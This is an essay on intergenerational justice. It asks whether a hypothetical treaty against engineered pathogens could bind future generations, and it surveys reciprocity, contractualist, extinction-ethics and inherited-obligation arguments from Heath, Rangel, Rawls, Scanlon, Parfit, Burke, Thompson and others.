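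Heath gives a real case of this kind of unravelling. He says Canada's baby boomers had paid so little into the Canada Pension Plan that it amounted to a massive transfer from younger people. Many boomers had come to expect the young to abandon the plan, and so wanted to leave it themselves. This supports his claim that people anticipate how later generations will react to bad terms. But the boomers were worried about people who would be working during their retirement. Experiments and growth models are a better guide to how people treat successors they will never meet.

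The retirement system that supports such promises is broader than state pensions. In a 2013 article, Heath illustrated his theory with pay-as-you-go pensions, in which today's workers pay for today's retired. In *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, Heath (2025) says he had been confused about these pensions. He now separates the retirement system from two ways of pooling risk, against outliving one's savings and against bad investment returns, which he thinks mainly involve people of about the same age. Private savers also belong to the retirement system, because younger workers will have to produce the food and care that the savings buy. Those workers could default, for example through hyperinflation. On this account, almost everyone who hopes to retire needs the next generation's cooperation.

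### Paying for safety through pensions

Existential safety, unlike a pension, usually doesn't give each generation something to withhold. If a treaty prevents an outbreak two hundred years from now, the people alive then will benefit whether or not they do anything for the signatories. The signatories would pay out of self-interest for the protection the treaty gives them, but it is harder to explain why they would also pay to protect later generations.

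Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, distinguishes forward goods, such as environmental protection, which benefit later generations, from backward goods, such as pensions, which benefit earlier ones. In his basic model, people live through youth, middle age and old age, and the middle-aged decide how much to spend on each kind of good. If they are selfish and can buy only forward goods, they spend nothing, because they benefit from past spending but not from their own.

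They will spend something if the next generation makes pensions depend on it. A retired person then receives support only if she both supported her own elders and invested in the future. Rangel finds that a generation will accept this arrangement if

*V*(*w* − *b* − *f*) + *B*(*b′*) ≥ *V*(*w*) + *B*(0).

Here *w* is lifetime wealth, *b* is spending on the old, *f* is spending on the future, and *b′* is the support the generation later receives. *V* is the value of private consumption, and *B* is the value of support in old age. The left side is what people get if they pay for both the old and the future, and the right side is what they get if they keep their money and receive no support in old age.

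The condition does not include the benefits to future people, so Rangel concludes that a cheap measure with modest benefits is easier to sustain than an expensive one with enormous benefits. This is a serious limitation for existential risk, because selfish people would pay no more to prevent extinction than the surplus from their pensions, even though preventing it might save every later generation.

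In the example with a cost of 3 and a benefit of 4, that surplus is 4*p* − 3. If successors are certain to exist and comply, each generation will spend up to 1 on safety. If the probability is 90 per cent, it will spend up to 0.6, at 80 per cent only 0.2, and at 75 per cent nothing. People would therefore have the least to spend on safety when their successors were in the most danger. They might spend more if doing so raised their own chance of collecting a pension, but this would not help with dangers further in the future.

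Population decline can also remove the surplus. If each young person still contributes 3 but the next generation is a quarter smaller, the care each old person receives falls from 4 to 3. The pension then brings no gain, even if successors are certain to contribute, and it cannot support any spending on safety.

Rangel also considers a version of the model with voters, who live for nine decades, work for five and are retired for the last two. The youngest workers oppose pensions because they would pay for decades before receiving anything. The very oldest favour pensions but oppose investment in the future, since nobody can punish them later. A majority for both therefore has to come from people between their forties and their seventies. Rangel suggests that an ageing electorate could therefore sometimes do more for future generations.

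His result also counts against entrenching pensions. If a constitution guarantees benefits unless a supermajority votes to remove them, older voters can block any cut, and middle-aged people no longer have to invest in the future to secure their retirement. Rangel suggests that a constitution could instead require a minimum amount of spending on future generations for every dollar spent on the elderly. For the pathogen treaty, such a rule might tie each year's pension budget to the budget for laboratory inspections.

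But someone has to establish the link and maintain it. Rangel's model also allows societies that support the old but neglect the future, or neglect both, and he admits that self-interest does not determine which of these outcomes occurs. He sees little sign that voters connect social security with the environment. This problem is similar to Arrhenius's complaint about Heath, since in both models people could cooperate on terms that leave later generations badly off.

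Secrecy can also undermine this kind of cooperation. Rangel reports a result by the economist Venkataraman Bhaskar that it can collapse when people see only what a limited number of their predecessors did. A generation that withholds pensions as a punishment looks like a defector to anyone who does not know what it was punishing. To judge it, later people must know what its parents did, and perhaps what its grandparents did. A government that hid a forbidden laboratory could therefore escape punishment and leave later people unsure whom to trust.

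### People who will never meet

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues in *A Contract on Future Generations?* that relations between generations create a worse collective action problem than the prisoner's dilemma, and that the chains proposed by Gauthier and others do not solve it. In a prisoner's dilemma, both suspects would gain if both stayed silent. When generations do not overlap, the first sacrifices something by showing restraint and receives nothing from those that follow. If it refuses, the second generation is in the same position with respect to the third.

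Heath would answer that real generations do overlap, so later generations can threaten earlier ones, through those in between, with an end to cooperation. But people two centuries away can make that threat only through many generations who are not yet in danger. Each of these must foresee that its successors will stop cooperating, and must believe that those successors foresee the same of theirs. If one generation ignores a distant danger and keeps paying pensions, its elders lose nothing by having caused it. This therefore protects remote people only if everyone in between reasons much further ahead than most voters do.

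Gardiner concludes that contract theorists need either to rethink their approach or develop a new contract theory for relations between generations. In practice, he treats the problem as one of institutional design, and his *Accepting Collective Responsibility for the Future* calls for a global constitutional convention focused on future generations. A convention could give living people reasons to act that the chain of overlapping generations does not, although its members would also have to be willing to put distant people's interests ahead of some of their own.

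Defenders of indirect reciprocity reply that people can repay a benefit to someone other than the person who gave it. Heath relies on this when he says workers support the old and later receive support from the young. Others apply the idea in the opposite direction, saying that people repay what they received from their predecessors by giving something comparable to their successors. The researchers living two centuries after the pathogen treaty would then owe their successors a world without the forbidden organisms, because they inherited such a world themselves.

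This second form reaches remote generations, but it depends on a sense of fairness, since a selfish person could keep the inheritance and give nothing back. Also, if what people owe depends on what they received, a generation that inherits badly guarded laboratories owes its successors little safety, even though those successors need more protection than usual. And much of what people inherit was never meant as a gift, such as railways, which earlier people built mainly to travel on.

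*Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation* bases the chain between generations on duty instead of exchange. Parents have a duty to provide for the children who exist today, those children will have the same duty to their own children, and so on indefinitely. Because each duty is owed to actual children, the argument avoids the non-identity problem. However, it requires people to care about their children's claims even when doing so does not benefit them, which is more than Gauthier wanted to assume.

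A bolder reply appeals to direct reciprocity, arguing that unborn people do benefit the living. Governments can borrow for long projects because lenders expect later taxpayers to repay the loans, and companies fund research partly because they expect to have customers decades from now. If everyone learned that humanity would end in 2100, much of this lending and investment would stop well before then, and many people alive today would lose income. On this view, the living already benefit from expecting that later people will exist and be able to carry on what they started. In return, self-interested people should leave those later people well enough off to do so.

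This argument gives the living a reason to avoid a certain and public end to humanity, but a much weaker reason to reduce uncertain risks. The fairly typical estimates that Bostrom describes, of 10 to 20 per cent over a century, amount to about 0.1 to 0.2 per cent a year if the danger is spread evenly. A lender might hardly notice a risk that small beside inflation or default. The benefit also depends on what people expect, so a government could keep it by hiding a danger. And if the living lost more by protecting later people than they gained from long-term investment, the argument would no longer support protecting them.

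Reglitz argues more generally, in *The Practice-Independence of Intergenerational Justice*, that distant generations share no practice that could create duties to distribute goods fairly. If people nevertheless owe distant generations more than a bare minimum, as many believe, those duties must have some other source. A defender of direct reciprocity could reply that markets and public debt already form such a practice, but one side makes all the decisions in it.

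Recent work has mostly moved away from exchange as the basis for duties to remote people. In *Justice Across Generations*, Gentile and Sacconi (2026) introduce four articles in the journal *Global Policy*. They distinguish two ideas of reciprocity that they trace to the philosopher John Rawls. Comparative reciprocity concerns mutual exchange, while noncomparative reciprocity concerns institutions that let citizens treat one another as free and equal. According to Gentile and Sacconi, none of the four contributors bases duties to remote generations on comparative reciprocity.

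Two of the articles deal with overlapping generations, between which exchange is at least possible. Gosseries would keep reciprocity but apply it to birth cohorts over whole lives, since an exchange between young and old is harder to keep fair when population size changes. Elisabetta Galeotti thinks such changes make comparative reciprocity unworkable. She proposes giving people enough at each stage of life, with more generous support for the young because early deprivation can do lasting harm. If either is right, the pension arrangements that Heath and Rangel rely on are less secure than their models suggest.

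On remote generations, Tiziana Andina argues that reciprocity fits relations among people who are alive together but fails for actions that affect people who could take no part in them. She instead proposes treating past, present and future people as members of one political community. Christie Hartley keeps reciprocity in its noncomparative form. She argues that citizens owe it to one another to maintain a community of mutual respect, and that they expect later people to inherit this project. A government that abandoned the pathogen treaty for a short-term gain might therefore be failing its own citizens as well as their successors. But Hartley is addressing people who already value that community, whereas Gauthier hoped to persuade people who cared only about their own advantage.

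## The case from terms that future people could not reasonably reject

Gauthier's contract is weakest where one side has nothing to offer. Other contract theorists start with people who already want to treat one another fairly, and look for terms that each person could accept when nobody may use superior power to get a better deal. Someone born in two hundred years cannot sign the pathogen treaty or threaten those who do, but the signatories can still ask whether they could justify its terms to her. Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, starts from the claim that principles for sharing benefits and burdens should be justifiable to everyone subject to them, including future generations. On this view, a good enough justification can take the place of consent.

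### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagines people in an "original position" choosing principles for the main institutions of their society. A veil of ignorance hides from them their class, wealth, talents and idea of a good life, as well as how developed their society is. Rawls thinks that whatever they choose will be fair, because nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves.

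Rawls thought that including future people by imagining everyone who will ever live at the same meeting would "stretch fantasy too far". He instead assumed that the parties are all alive at one time but do not know when that is, which he called the present time of entry interpretation. Arrhenius and Andersson point out in *Constructivist Contractualism and Future Generations* that the parties cannot change what earlier generations did, so if they know they are contemporaries, they lose nothing by adopting a principle that nobody owes later people anything.

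In 1971 Rawls avoided this result by assuming that each party cares about someone in the next generation. A man who cares about his son has a reason to protect the granddaughter his son cares about, and so on down the family line. In *Justice and Future Generations*, Hubin (1976) doubts that the chain reaches so far. Parties who care about their children and grandchildren could agree to save enough for those two generations and no more. Rawls might answer that their children will one day love children of their own. But if the parties may consider what their children will care about in real life, Hubin sees no reason why they may not also consider what they themselves will care about. They would then save for their children anyway, and Rawls would not need the special assumption.

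Arrhenius and Andersson also object that Rawls's 1971 account gives different reasons for protecting contemporaries and people in the remote future. Someone who plants a bomb in a park and kills several children acts wrongly. So does someone who plants a time bomb there that kills several children some generations later, and most people would give the same reasons in both cases. In Rawls's account, the parties protect their contemporaries as free and equal persons, but they protect remote people only because harm to them would distress somebody closer.

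Rawls later dropped the family ties and had the parties choose the savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Since they don't know when they will live, they have reason to avoid both a lax principle, which would hurt them if they lived late, and a severe one, which would hurt them if they lived early. Under the resulting just savings principle, each generation saves a fair share until society can support just institutions, and afterwards needs only to preserve them.

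One can treat safety the same way. Parties who might live two centuries after the pathogen treaty would want their predecessors to have kept deadly organisms out of the world. But they might also live when it is signed, so they would not want any generation to impoverish itself with precautions.

This method suits extinction less well than saving. Arrhenius and Andersson report that Gardiner found that Rawls's revised account has difficulty with the first generation, which had no predecessors, and with choices that affect how many generations there will be. Hubin had noticed a related puzzle. Rawls's parties must belong to generations with enough resources for justice to be possible, but which generations those are depends partly on the savings principle the parties choose. Existential risk makes the puzzle worse. Anyone in the original position knows that she exists, and so knows that no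 earlier gamble ended humanity. A reckless principle might mean fewer generations, but those that never existed would have no representative to object to it.

### Whose beliefs set the terms

Even if every generation has a representative, present people supply the beliefs that shape the bargain. Arrhenius and Andersson call the question of whose beliefs count the "new assignment problem". Rawls's parties bargain over primary goods, which he thinks every free and equal citizen needs: basic rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. He derives this list from ideas implicit in the public culture of a modern democracy. A list derived from the culture of two hundred years ago would have been rather different, and one derived two hundred years from now probably will be too. So even if Rawls's list is neutral between citizens who disagree today,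 it may not be neutral between them and their descendants.

For example, the signatories of the pathogen treaty might value privacy so highly that they allow inspectors into laboratories only with a month's notice. After a terrible epidemic, their descendants might think this absurd.

A defender of Rawls could reply that some ideals last, such as the ideal of citizens as free and equal. Arrhenius and Andersson answer that people may reinterpret an ideal or abandon it. They imagine Ada, born while her society is still a liberal democracy, and Bea, born after it has become authoritarian. It would be very odd if people today owed justice to Ada but not to Bea, who merely had worse luck.

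Rawls could avoid the problem by appealing to interests that people share in every culture, but he would then give up his method of starting from the beliefs of one society. For the worst dangers, he would lose little by this, since people in almost any culture have a reason to avoid dying in a plague. Shared interests would not settle finer questions, such as how much notice inspectors should give. Arrhenius and Andersson think that T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism escapes the new assignment problem, because Scanlon intends the standard of reasonableness to be the same in all societies. But living people must still judge what is reasonable, and their culture may mislead them.

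### Scanlon's test and the treaty

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any principles for general behaviour that no one could reasonably reject. Roughly, a person can reasonably reject a principle if she has a stronger objection to it than anyone has to some alternative. She may appeal to her welfare or to unfairness, but each objection must be made from a single person's standpoint, so a million people with slight headaches cannot combine their complaints to outweigh one person's death.

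Objections can come from people who are not yet alive. Some philosophers argue that future people cannot have rights, because people who do not exist cannot have anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* answers that future people will have rights when they exist, based on the interests they have then, and that present actions can damage those interests.

With the pathogen treaty, patients with the new disease object to a total ban because they may die without the cure. Everyone else objects to allowing the research because a leak may kill them. Both groups fear death, so the comparison between their objections depends on how likely each death is and on when one makes it.

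Suppose nobody knows who will fall ill, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of catching the disease, which is always fatal. The research has an even chance of producing a cure, and a leak would kill half of humanity. Allowing the research lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 20,000 and raises it by half the chance of a leak. Banning the research makes everyone safer if the chance of a leak is above 1 in 10,000. If the disease would strike 1 person in 100, the research would be worth a risk of a leak of up to 1 in 100. If it struck 1 in 10,000 but disabled people instead of killing them, and they thought this a tenth as bad as dying, the limit would fall to 1 in 100,000.

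The result changes once doctors know who the patients are. Each patient is certain to die under the ban but has nearly an even chance of living if the research goes ahead. If the chance of a leak is 10 per cent, everyone else faces an added 5 per cent chance of death. Johann Frick has defended *ex ante* contractualism, on which the strength of a person's claim depends on her prospects before anyone knows the outcome, and the strongest individual claim prevails. Taken alone, that rule would favour the research, even though the expected number of deaths from a leak would be 400 million in a population of eight billion.

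*Ex post* contractualists instead compare the harms that people would actually suffer. A patient's death and a plague victim's death are equally bad, and Scanlon allows numbers to break ties between equal harms, so these contractualists can easily justify the ban. But an *ex post* view that ignored probability would also forbid air travel, because a plane will sometimes crash and kill someone on the ground, and that death is a greater harm than the inconvenience to any passenger of not flying. Bastian Steuwer thinks it is unhelpful to frame the debate as a choice between prospects and outcomes.

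Scanlon's emphasis on principles for general use partly protects against the first of these results. A principle that lets any generation's laboratories proceed whenever patients are desperate will apply many times. If a hundred projects each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10 per cent. The patients have a stronger objection to the treaty's lack of exemptions than to the ban itself. If a few closely supervised laboratories could look for a cure with little added risk to everyone else, the patients could reasonably reject a treaty that forbade it.

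Compliance also costs money. *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, an essay named after the Against Malaria Foundation, argues that contractualism generally favours helping very poor people alive today over protecting future people, even when the latter has the higher expected value. A child who will probably die of malaria without help has a far stronger individual claim than someone whose risk of dying in a distant pandemic would fall by a tiny fraction. Scanlon's test therefore supports a ban on making the organisms more firmly than it supports an expensive worldwide inspection system, at least while the money could save identifiable lives.

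### A contract that nobody signed

Ronald Dworkin objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. His willingness to sell on Monday does not entitle a buyer to the painting for $100 on Wednesday. The patients could make the same objection. Perhaps they would have accepted a total ban before anyone had heard of the new disease, but they did not accept it, and they know more now.

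Rawls can agree that imagined consent does not oblige anyone. He described the original position as an "expository device", a way of working out what fairness implies. Hubin also stresses that no generation actually agrees to the principles, and concludes from this that they apply whenever cooperation is both possible and necessary. The argument's force comes from the reasons that would lead fair-minded people to agree. If the sale of the painting was unfair because the owner lacked information, a fair hypothetical bargain has to account for what the parties don't know, for example by including terms for diseases that nobody has foreseen.

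A problem with this reply is that if the reasons alone create the duty, actually signing the pathogen treaty seems to add nothing. The researchers two centuries later would have the same duty even if their ancestors had never met, provided that nobody could reasonably reject the same principle.

### People who owe their existence to the choice

The non-identity problem threatens these theories because they rely on individual complaints. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit, who named the problem, described a community that chooses a risky energy policy. The policy raises living standards for a century but leaves nuclear waste buried in ground that is stable at first. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people. Their lives were worth living, and they would not have existed under the safer policy. Even a small policy can affect who is born.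 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the European Commission found that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births.

Parfit thought the community had acted badly, but not because it had made its victims worse off. He looked for a principle about how good outcomes are, regardless of who lives in them. Scanlon cannot simply borrow such a principle, because he does not accept an outcome's impersonal badness as a ground for rejecting anything.

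Rahul Kumar offered contractualists another answer in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003). In his view, to wrong someone is to deny her the consideration that a person in her position is entitled to expect. Whoever lives above the buried waste is entitled to expect that earlier people did not treat her safety as unimportant, no matter which particular person she turns out to be. An act can also wrong someone without harming him. In James Woodward's example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The airline wronged him even though its refusal saved his life.

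In *Being Fair to Future People* (2007), Jeffrey Reiman uses Rawls's veil of ignorance instead. People in the original position do not know which individuals they are, so they want good living conditions for whoever they turn out to be and have no reason to care whether a policy brings one individual or another into existence. Cormack also argues that the living can wrong future people without harming them, and infers that the living have humanitarian obligations to them as bearers of rights.

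These answers are harder to accept when the supposed victim is glad about the choice. A woman living above the waste may love her life and know that she would not have existed under the safe policy, so it is odd to say that she would reject a principle permitting the risky one. Kumar would reply that her gratitude does not settle what she was entitled to, just as the man's relief does not excuse the airline. If he is right, the patient who lacks a cure and the person who dies in an outbreak both still have complaints, and the contractualist can still compare them.

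### Extinction and people who are never born

Kumar's and Reiman's arguments both require that someone will exist. Extinction prevents people from existing, and Parfit thought this made it far worse than other disasters. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. He supposed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second would also end a history that might have lasted a very long time.

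Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argues that a contractualist can use only the last two, because people who are never born have no standpoint from which to reject a principle, and the loss of civilisation matters only through its effects on particular people.

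Her conclusion still implies that releasing a pathogen would be wrong, because people alive two centuries from now could object to being killed, and people terrified by the danger could object to that fear. But it also implies that an outbreak that kills everyone would wrong only slightly more people than one that kills 99 per cent. And if everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, the end of humanity might wrong no one.

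Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, also rejects the idea that people should ensure humanity's survival in order to maximise the number of happy lives. He argues instead that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the appropriate response to that value. He can therefore say that something important would be lost in a painless extinction, even though no unborn person would have been deprived of a life.

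Frick's reason lies outside Scanlon's test, at least if the value of humanity is impersonal. Scanlon intended the test to cover what people owe to one another, and he allowed that they may have other reasons to protect things of value. Frick can therefore explain why the researchers should care about extinction, but not how much the patients must give up for humanity's sake when no particular person has a complaint as strong as theirs. It is also unclear what has to survive, because philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways, as Finneron-Burns points out in a later paper, *‘Humanity’*. A few survivors who never rebuilt civilisation would preserve humanity's value if the word means the biological species, but they might not if it means a shared history of science and art.

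In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) criticise both Finneron-Burns and Frick for assuming that merely possible people cannot have a claim to be brought into existence. They argue that nothing inherent in either moral theory rules out such a claim. If possible people have one, contractualists could treat extinction as a wrong to them and would have a much stronger case for the treaty. But the claim is hard to confine to extinction, since couples who decide against having a child would also leave someone with a complaint. The couple's reasons may usually be stronger, but they would still have to justify their decision to a person who never exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, calls it implausible that anyone has a right to existence as such.

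The dispute matters less for the pathogen treaty, because the outbreak the signatories fear would kill billions of people who exist, and each of them could object to it. The dispute matters more when a precaution would burden living people heavily and its main benefit would be that more generations get to exist.

### A duty that comes before the treaty

If the terms bind because nobody could reasonably reject them, the duty to keep them may not depend on an agreement at all. Rawls distinguishes obligations, which people take on through voluntary acts such as promising, from natural duties, which they have regardless of any agreement. His natural duties include not harming the innocent and helping people in need. Every generation plausibly has a natural duty not to expose others to serious danger without a good enough reason. Someone who plants a time bomb wrongs its victims without having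 promised them anything, which supports extending this duty to people in the distant future.

On the natural duty argument, as on the reading of Jefferson that makes every generation a tenant, the pathogen treaty only specifies a duty that people already have and helps them coordinate. Traffic law does the same for the duty to drive safely. Neither side of the road is morally better, but once a country has chosen the left, anyone who drives on the right endangers others and so acts wrongly. Drivers born long after the choice must also keep left, but nobody thinks of this as obeying the people who made it.

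The treaty's clauses would bind later people to different degrees. Suppose it forbids releasing a deadly organism, bans work on any organism that kills more than 30 per cent of the people it infects, and requires laboratories to give foreign inspectors 60 days' notice of new projects. The researchers would be obliged not to release the organism even without the treaty. The 30 per cent threshold is partly arbitrary, since 25 or 35 might have worked as well, but inspectors need a common threshold, and a laboratory that set its own would make violations harder to detect. The notice period matters only while inspectors use it.

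The more specific measures are therefore binding only if they protect people reasonably well, other parties still follow them, and departing from them alone would do damage. The argument gives a generation wide freedom to revise the treaty together, but gives its individual members very little freedom to ignore it. If all the parties replaced the figure of 30 per cent with a better test of danger, they would break no duty to the signatories. A single laboratory that secretly adopted the same test would still act wrongly, because others could no longer tell a careful exception from a reckless one.

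The negotiators' expertise can strengthen a measure's authority for a time. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is normally legitimate when following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than relying on their own judgement would. The negotiators might meet this condition if they understood containment better than most governments did. After two hundred years of research, they probably would no longer have this advantage, and their technical limits would then have little authority. A rule against laboratories certifying their own safety might last longer, because scientists who want to finish a project are likely to underestimate its dangers in any century.

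Rawls also proposes a natural duty to support just institutions that exist and apply to us. This duty would support the treaty only if the treaty applied to future people, and A. John Simmons questioned what it takes for an institution to apply to someone. He imagined an institute that promotes the interests of philosophers and demands dues from all of them. Even if its rules are just, it cannot make a philosopher liable for the dues simply by declaring that she is covered. Likewise, the treaty's drafters cannot make it apply to all future people simply by writing that it does.

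Jeremy Waldron answers that people who cannot avoid affecting one another have to settle their disputes under common rules, whether or not they chose to join. They should support the just institution that already settles those disputes, since competing ones would defeat the purpose. Engineered pathogens put almost everyone in that position. A country that left the treaty and built its own laboratories would endanger its neighbours, whereas a philosopher can ignore the institute without endangering her colleagues.

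Waldron's answer depends on the treaty still working. If most states had abandoned it, the rest would have no reason to keep notifying inspectors who never came, though they would still have to contain deadly organisms. Because this duty applies equally to every country, it gives the signatories' descendants no more reason to comply than it gives anyone else. An earlier government's signature gives its country a further reason to keep the treaty only if a political community can inherit obligations.

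## The case from inherited obligations and lasting self-government

*The state as a moral person and the problem of transgenerational binding* (Leshem, 2018) describes modern states as implicitly assuming that one generation can bind later ones through laws and contracts. For example, a party that wins an election must repay what its defeated rival borrowed. The usual legal explanation is that the state made the promise and still exists. Jefferson would not accept this, because he thought a group has no rights beyond the sum of its members' rights. On his view, a promise by the state is only a promise by certain people, who may now be dead.

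Two arguments are meant to give living citizens a better reason to comply. The first is that they inherit obligations from what earlier members of their lasting community promised or gave up. The second is that some constraints leave later people better able to govern themselves, whether or not anyone promised anything.

### Burke's partnership

Edmund Burke, whose *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790) provoked Paine's reply, agrees that society is a contract. But he denies that the living may dissolve it when they please, as they might a partnership to trade in pepper or tobacco. He argues that society's aims, including science, art and virtue, take many generations to achieve, so its partners include the dead and the unborn as well as the living. He calls the living "temporary possessors and life-renters".

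Safety from engineered pathogens fits this description well, since no single generation can keep humanity safe for a thousand years. But people who share an aim may disagree about how to pursue it, and Burke's partners include the dead and the unborn, who cannot be asked whether to allow an exemption for a new disease or how much risk to accept. The living therefore have to judge what the partnership requires, which gives them much of the control that Jefferson wanted for them.

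Burke would have wanted future generations to hesitate before discarding an arrangement that reflects the experience of many people. But he accepted that such arrangements may sometimes be altered, and wrote that a state with no means of change has no means of preserving itself. He would probably have thought a treaty that nobody could amend was badly made.

### Keeping the treaties of predecessors

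The philosopher Janna Thompson gives living people a more definite reason to comply. In *Inherited Obligations and Generational Continuity* (1999), she separates promises that end when the promiser dies, such as marriage vows, from promises that people expect their successors to keep. Treaties usually outlive the people who make them. A government that signs a hundred-year treaty is asking people who do not yet exist to carry it out. If it thinks they ought to, it should also keep the treaties it inherits, because it should treat like cases alike.

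In her later essay *Identity and Obligation in a Transgenerational Polity*, Thompson supports this appeal to consistency by claiming that people have "lifetime-transcending interests", meaning interests in what happened before they were born or will happen after they die. Someone may care, for example, how her grandchildren fare or whether her country survives. Thompson finds it hard to imagine a meaningful life without such interests, and concludes that a society should maintain practices that let people rely on their successors.

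She illustrates this with an atheist whose Aunt Mabel wanted a Christian burial with all her organs intact. The atheist would prefer to donate her organs and cremate her body. But he wants his successors to respect his wishes about his own body, so he has a reason to respect her wishes too. The argument rests on interests people have while they are alive, so it does not depend on whether the dead can be harmed.

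Thompson argues that political communities also owe one another respect as lasting communities, so each should keep its agreements with the others unless it has a good moral reason not to. If one generation breaks an agreement without an excuse and does not make amends, its successors inherit the duty to make them. A country that secretly made a forbidden pathogen would then owe its neighbours amends even after everyone who worked in the laboratory had died.

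A generation could avoid the charge of inconsistency by asking nothing of its successors. Jefferson could sign treaties for nineteen years at a time and ignore older ones. Thompson can reply that this would put his generation at a disadvantage, because other states would give up little in return for a promise that was about to expire. But a generation might accept that disadvantage to keep its freedom, and then her appeal to consistency would not apply to it. In practice, few governments are in this position, since most want their own treaties to last.

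Consistency also limits what the signatories may ask. Thompson thinks people can work out which demands on their successors are legitimate by considering which they would accept from their predecessors. She does not think parents may demand that their children keep a particular religion, or that anyone may require successors to continue his or her projects.

Suppose the European powers that met at Vienna in 1815 had permanently banned the deliberate infection of animals with disease, without exception. The ban would have blocked Louis Pasteur's rabies vaccine, which he developed in the 1880s by infecting rabbits. Few people today would think they had to obey it. If the signatories of the pathogen treaty would not obey it either, they cannot consistently expect people two hundred years from now to obey a ban with no provision for medical discoveries. They could still expect those people to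 follow a demanding procedure before changing the ban.

### From states to humanity

Thompson's account suits a treaty among states because each party owes its compliance to the others. A country that withdrew on its own would wrong the rest. But if all the parties agreed to end the treaty, no state would have a complaint, even if their decision endangered everyone born afterwards. The account would not oblige humanity as a whole to keep the treaty, because humanity has made no promise to any other community.

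Burke did extend his partnership beyond individual states. He called each state's contract a clause in a "great primaeval contract of eternal society", but he meant an order established by God, so the idea is of little help to a secular reader.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Evaluating Extreme Technological Risk*, take a social contract approach that covers obligations to the past, to the future and to humanity as a whole. In 2020 they had proposed a basis for obligations to the past, called the Unfinished Business Account. Suppose Michael gives part of his liver to a stranger, Jeff, although this will shorten Michael's life by ten years. Jeff drinks heavily after the operation and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Beard and Kaczmarek think Jeff wronged Michael by wasting his sacrifice. They argue that letting humanity die out would similarly wrong the people who made sacrifices for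 those alive today.

This argument can apply across borders, because sacrifices often benefit people in other countries. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. If he helped prevent a nuclear war, people almost everywhere owe him something.

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns objects that nobody can betray a trust without a prior agreement. If she gave her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they would start a college fund for their children, they would not betray her by spending it on a new kitchen. In *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours would betray her trust, but might be justified in doing so. By trust they mean an expectation that people will respond to the moral reasons a sacrifice creates. Such trust requires no agreement and does not make the giver's wishes decisive.

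In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns also argues that it is unclear what counts as realising the benefits of a sacrifice. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that a sacrifice can be more or less worthwhile, so they don't need to specify how much the beneficiaries must do. In their view, whether people have an obligation depends on how much more worthwhile they could make the sacrifice, how great the burden would be, and how well it fits with what they are already disposed to bear.

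Finneron-Burns's other main criticism is that the argument assumes coming into existence can benefit people. Kaczmarek and Beard accept this assumption, but they do not claim that unborn people have a right to exist. On their account, the complaint about extinction belongs to the people who made the sacrifices. A contractualist who thinks that only actual people can have complaints could therefore still object to a painless extinction. That objection is difficult to make on Finneron-Burns's own account of why extinction is wrong.

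The account supports preserving humanity much better than it supports the detailed terms of the pathogen treaty. Kaczmarek and Beard say that people who make a sacrifice cannot oblige others to make a greater one than they themselves originally accepted. The signatories gave up research that might have helped them, whereas a patient with the new disease may lose her life, so their sacrifice gives them only a weak claim on her. And if a well-guarded laboratory could find the cure at little risk to anyone else, letting it try might make better use of the signatories' sacrifice than a total ban would.

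### Unjust commitments

A promise to do something seriously wrong does not oblige even the person who makes it. A government that promised to hand over refugees for execution would have no duty to do so, and its successors cannot inherit a duty that it never had. This partly answers the objection that if communities inherit past commitments, they must inherit the unjust ones too.

Cases where the promised act is innocent but the bargain was corrupt are harder. Suppose a dictator agreed that his poor country would pay for the treaty's inspections for a century, in return for a loan that he then stole. Lawyers discuss such cases under the doctrine of odious debt, which the jurist Alexander Sack set out in 1927 and Gosseries examines in *Should They Honor the Promises of Their Parents' Leaders?* (2007). Sack asked whether the regime used the money in the public interest and, if it did not, whether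 the lender knew. He applied the same test to monarchies and democracies. If the lender did not know, the borrowing country bears the whole loss.

Gosseries argues that a theory of fair distribution deals with sovereign debt better, partly because it can treat the generation that borrowed and the generation that repays as different people. He also wants to preserve lenders' incentives to lend to the poor. States negotiating about catastrophic risks have a similar concern, since few would give up a weapons programme in return for a promise that the other side's next government could easily declare void. Later generations therefore have a reason to renegotiate the inspection payments openly while continuing to observe the ban.

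A fair agreement may also become unfair. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Superseding Historical Injustice* (1992) that changed circumstances can weaken a claim to return stolen land, for instance when other people now depend on it. If he is right, changed circumstances can plausibly also alter what people owe under old promises. The new disease might be such a change, and Thompson's exception for good moral reasons allows for it. But a generation that wants to escape a burden can easily persuade itself that circumstances have changed.

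### Constraints that make later choice possible

People who think promises cannot be inherited may still defend some constraints on later generations. In *Passions and Constraint* (1995), the political theorist Stephen Holmes compares constitutional rules to the rules of grammar, which help people say what they want. Voters cannot choose a government until they have rules about who may vote and how to count the votes. A generation that inherits workable rules can spend its time on other questions.

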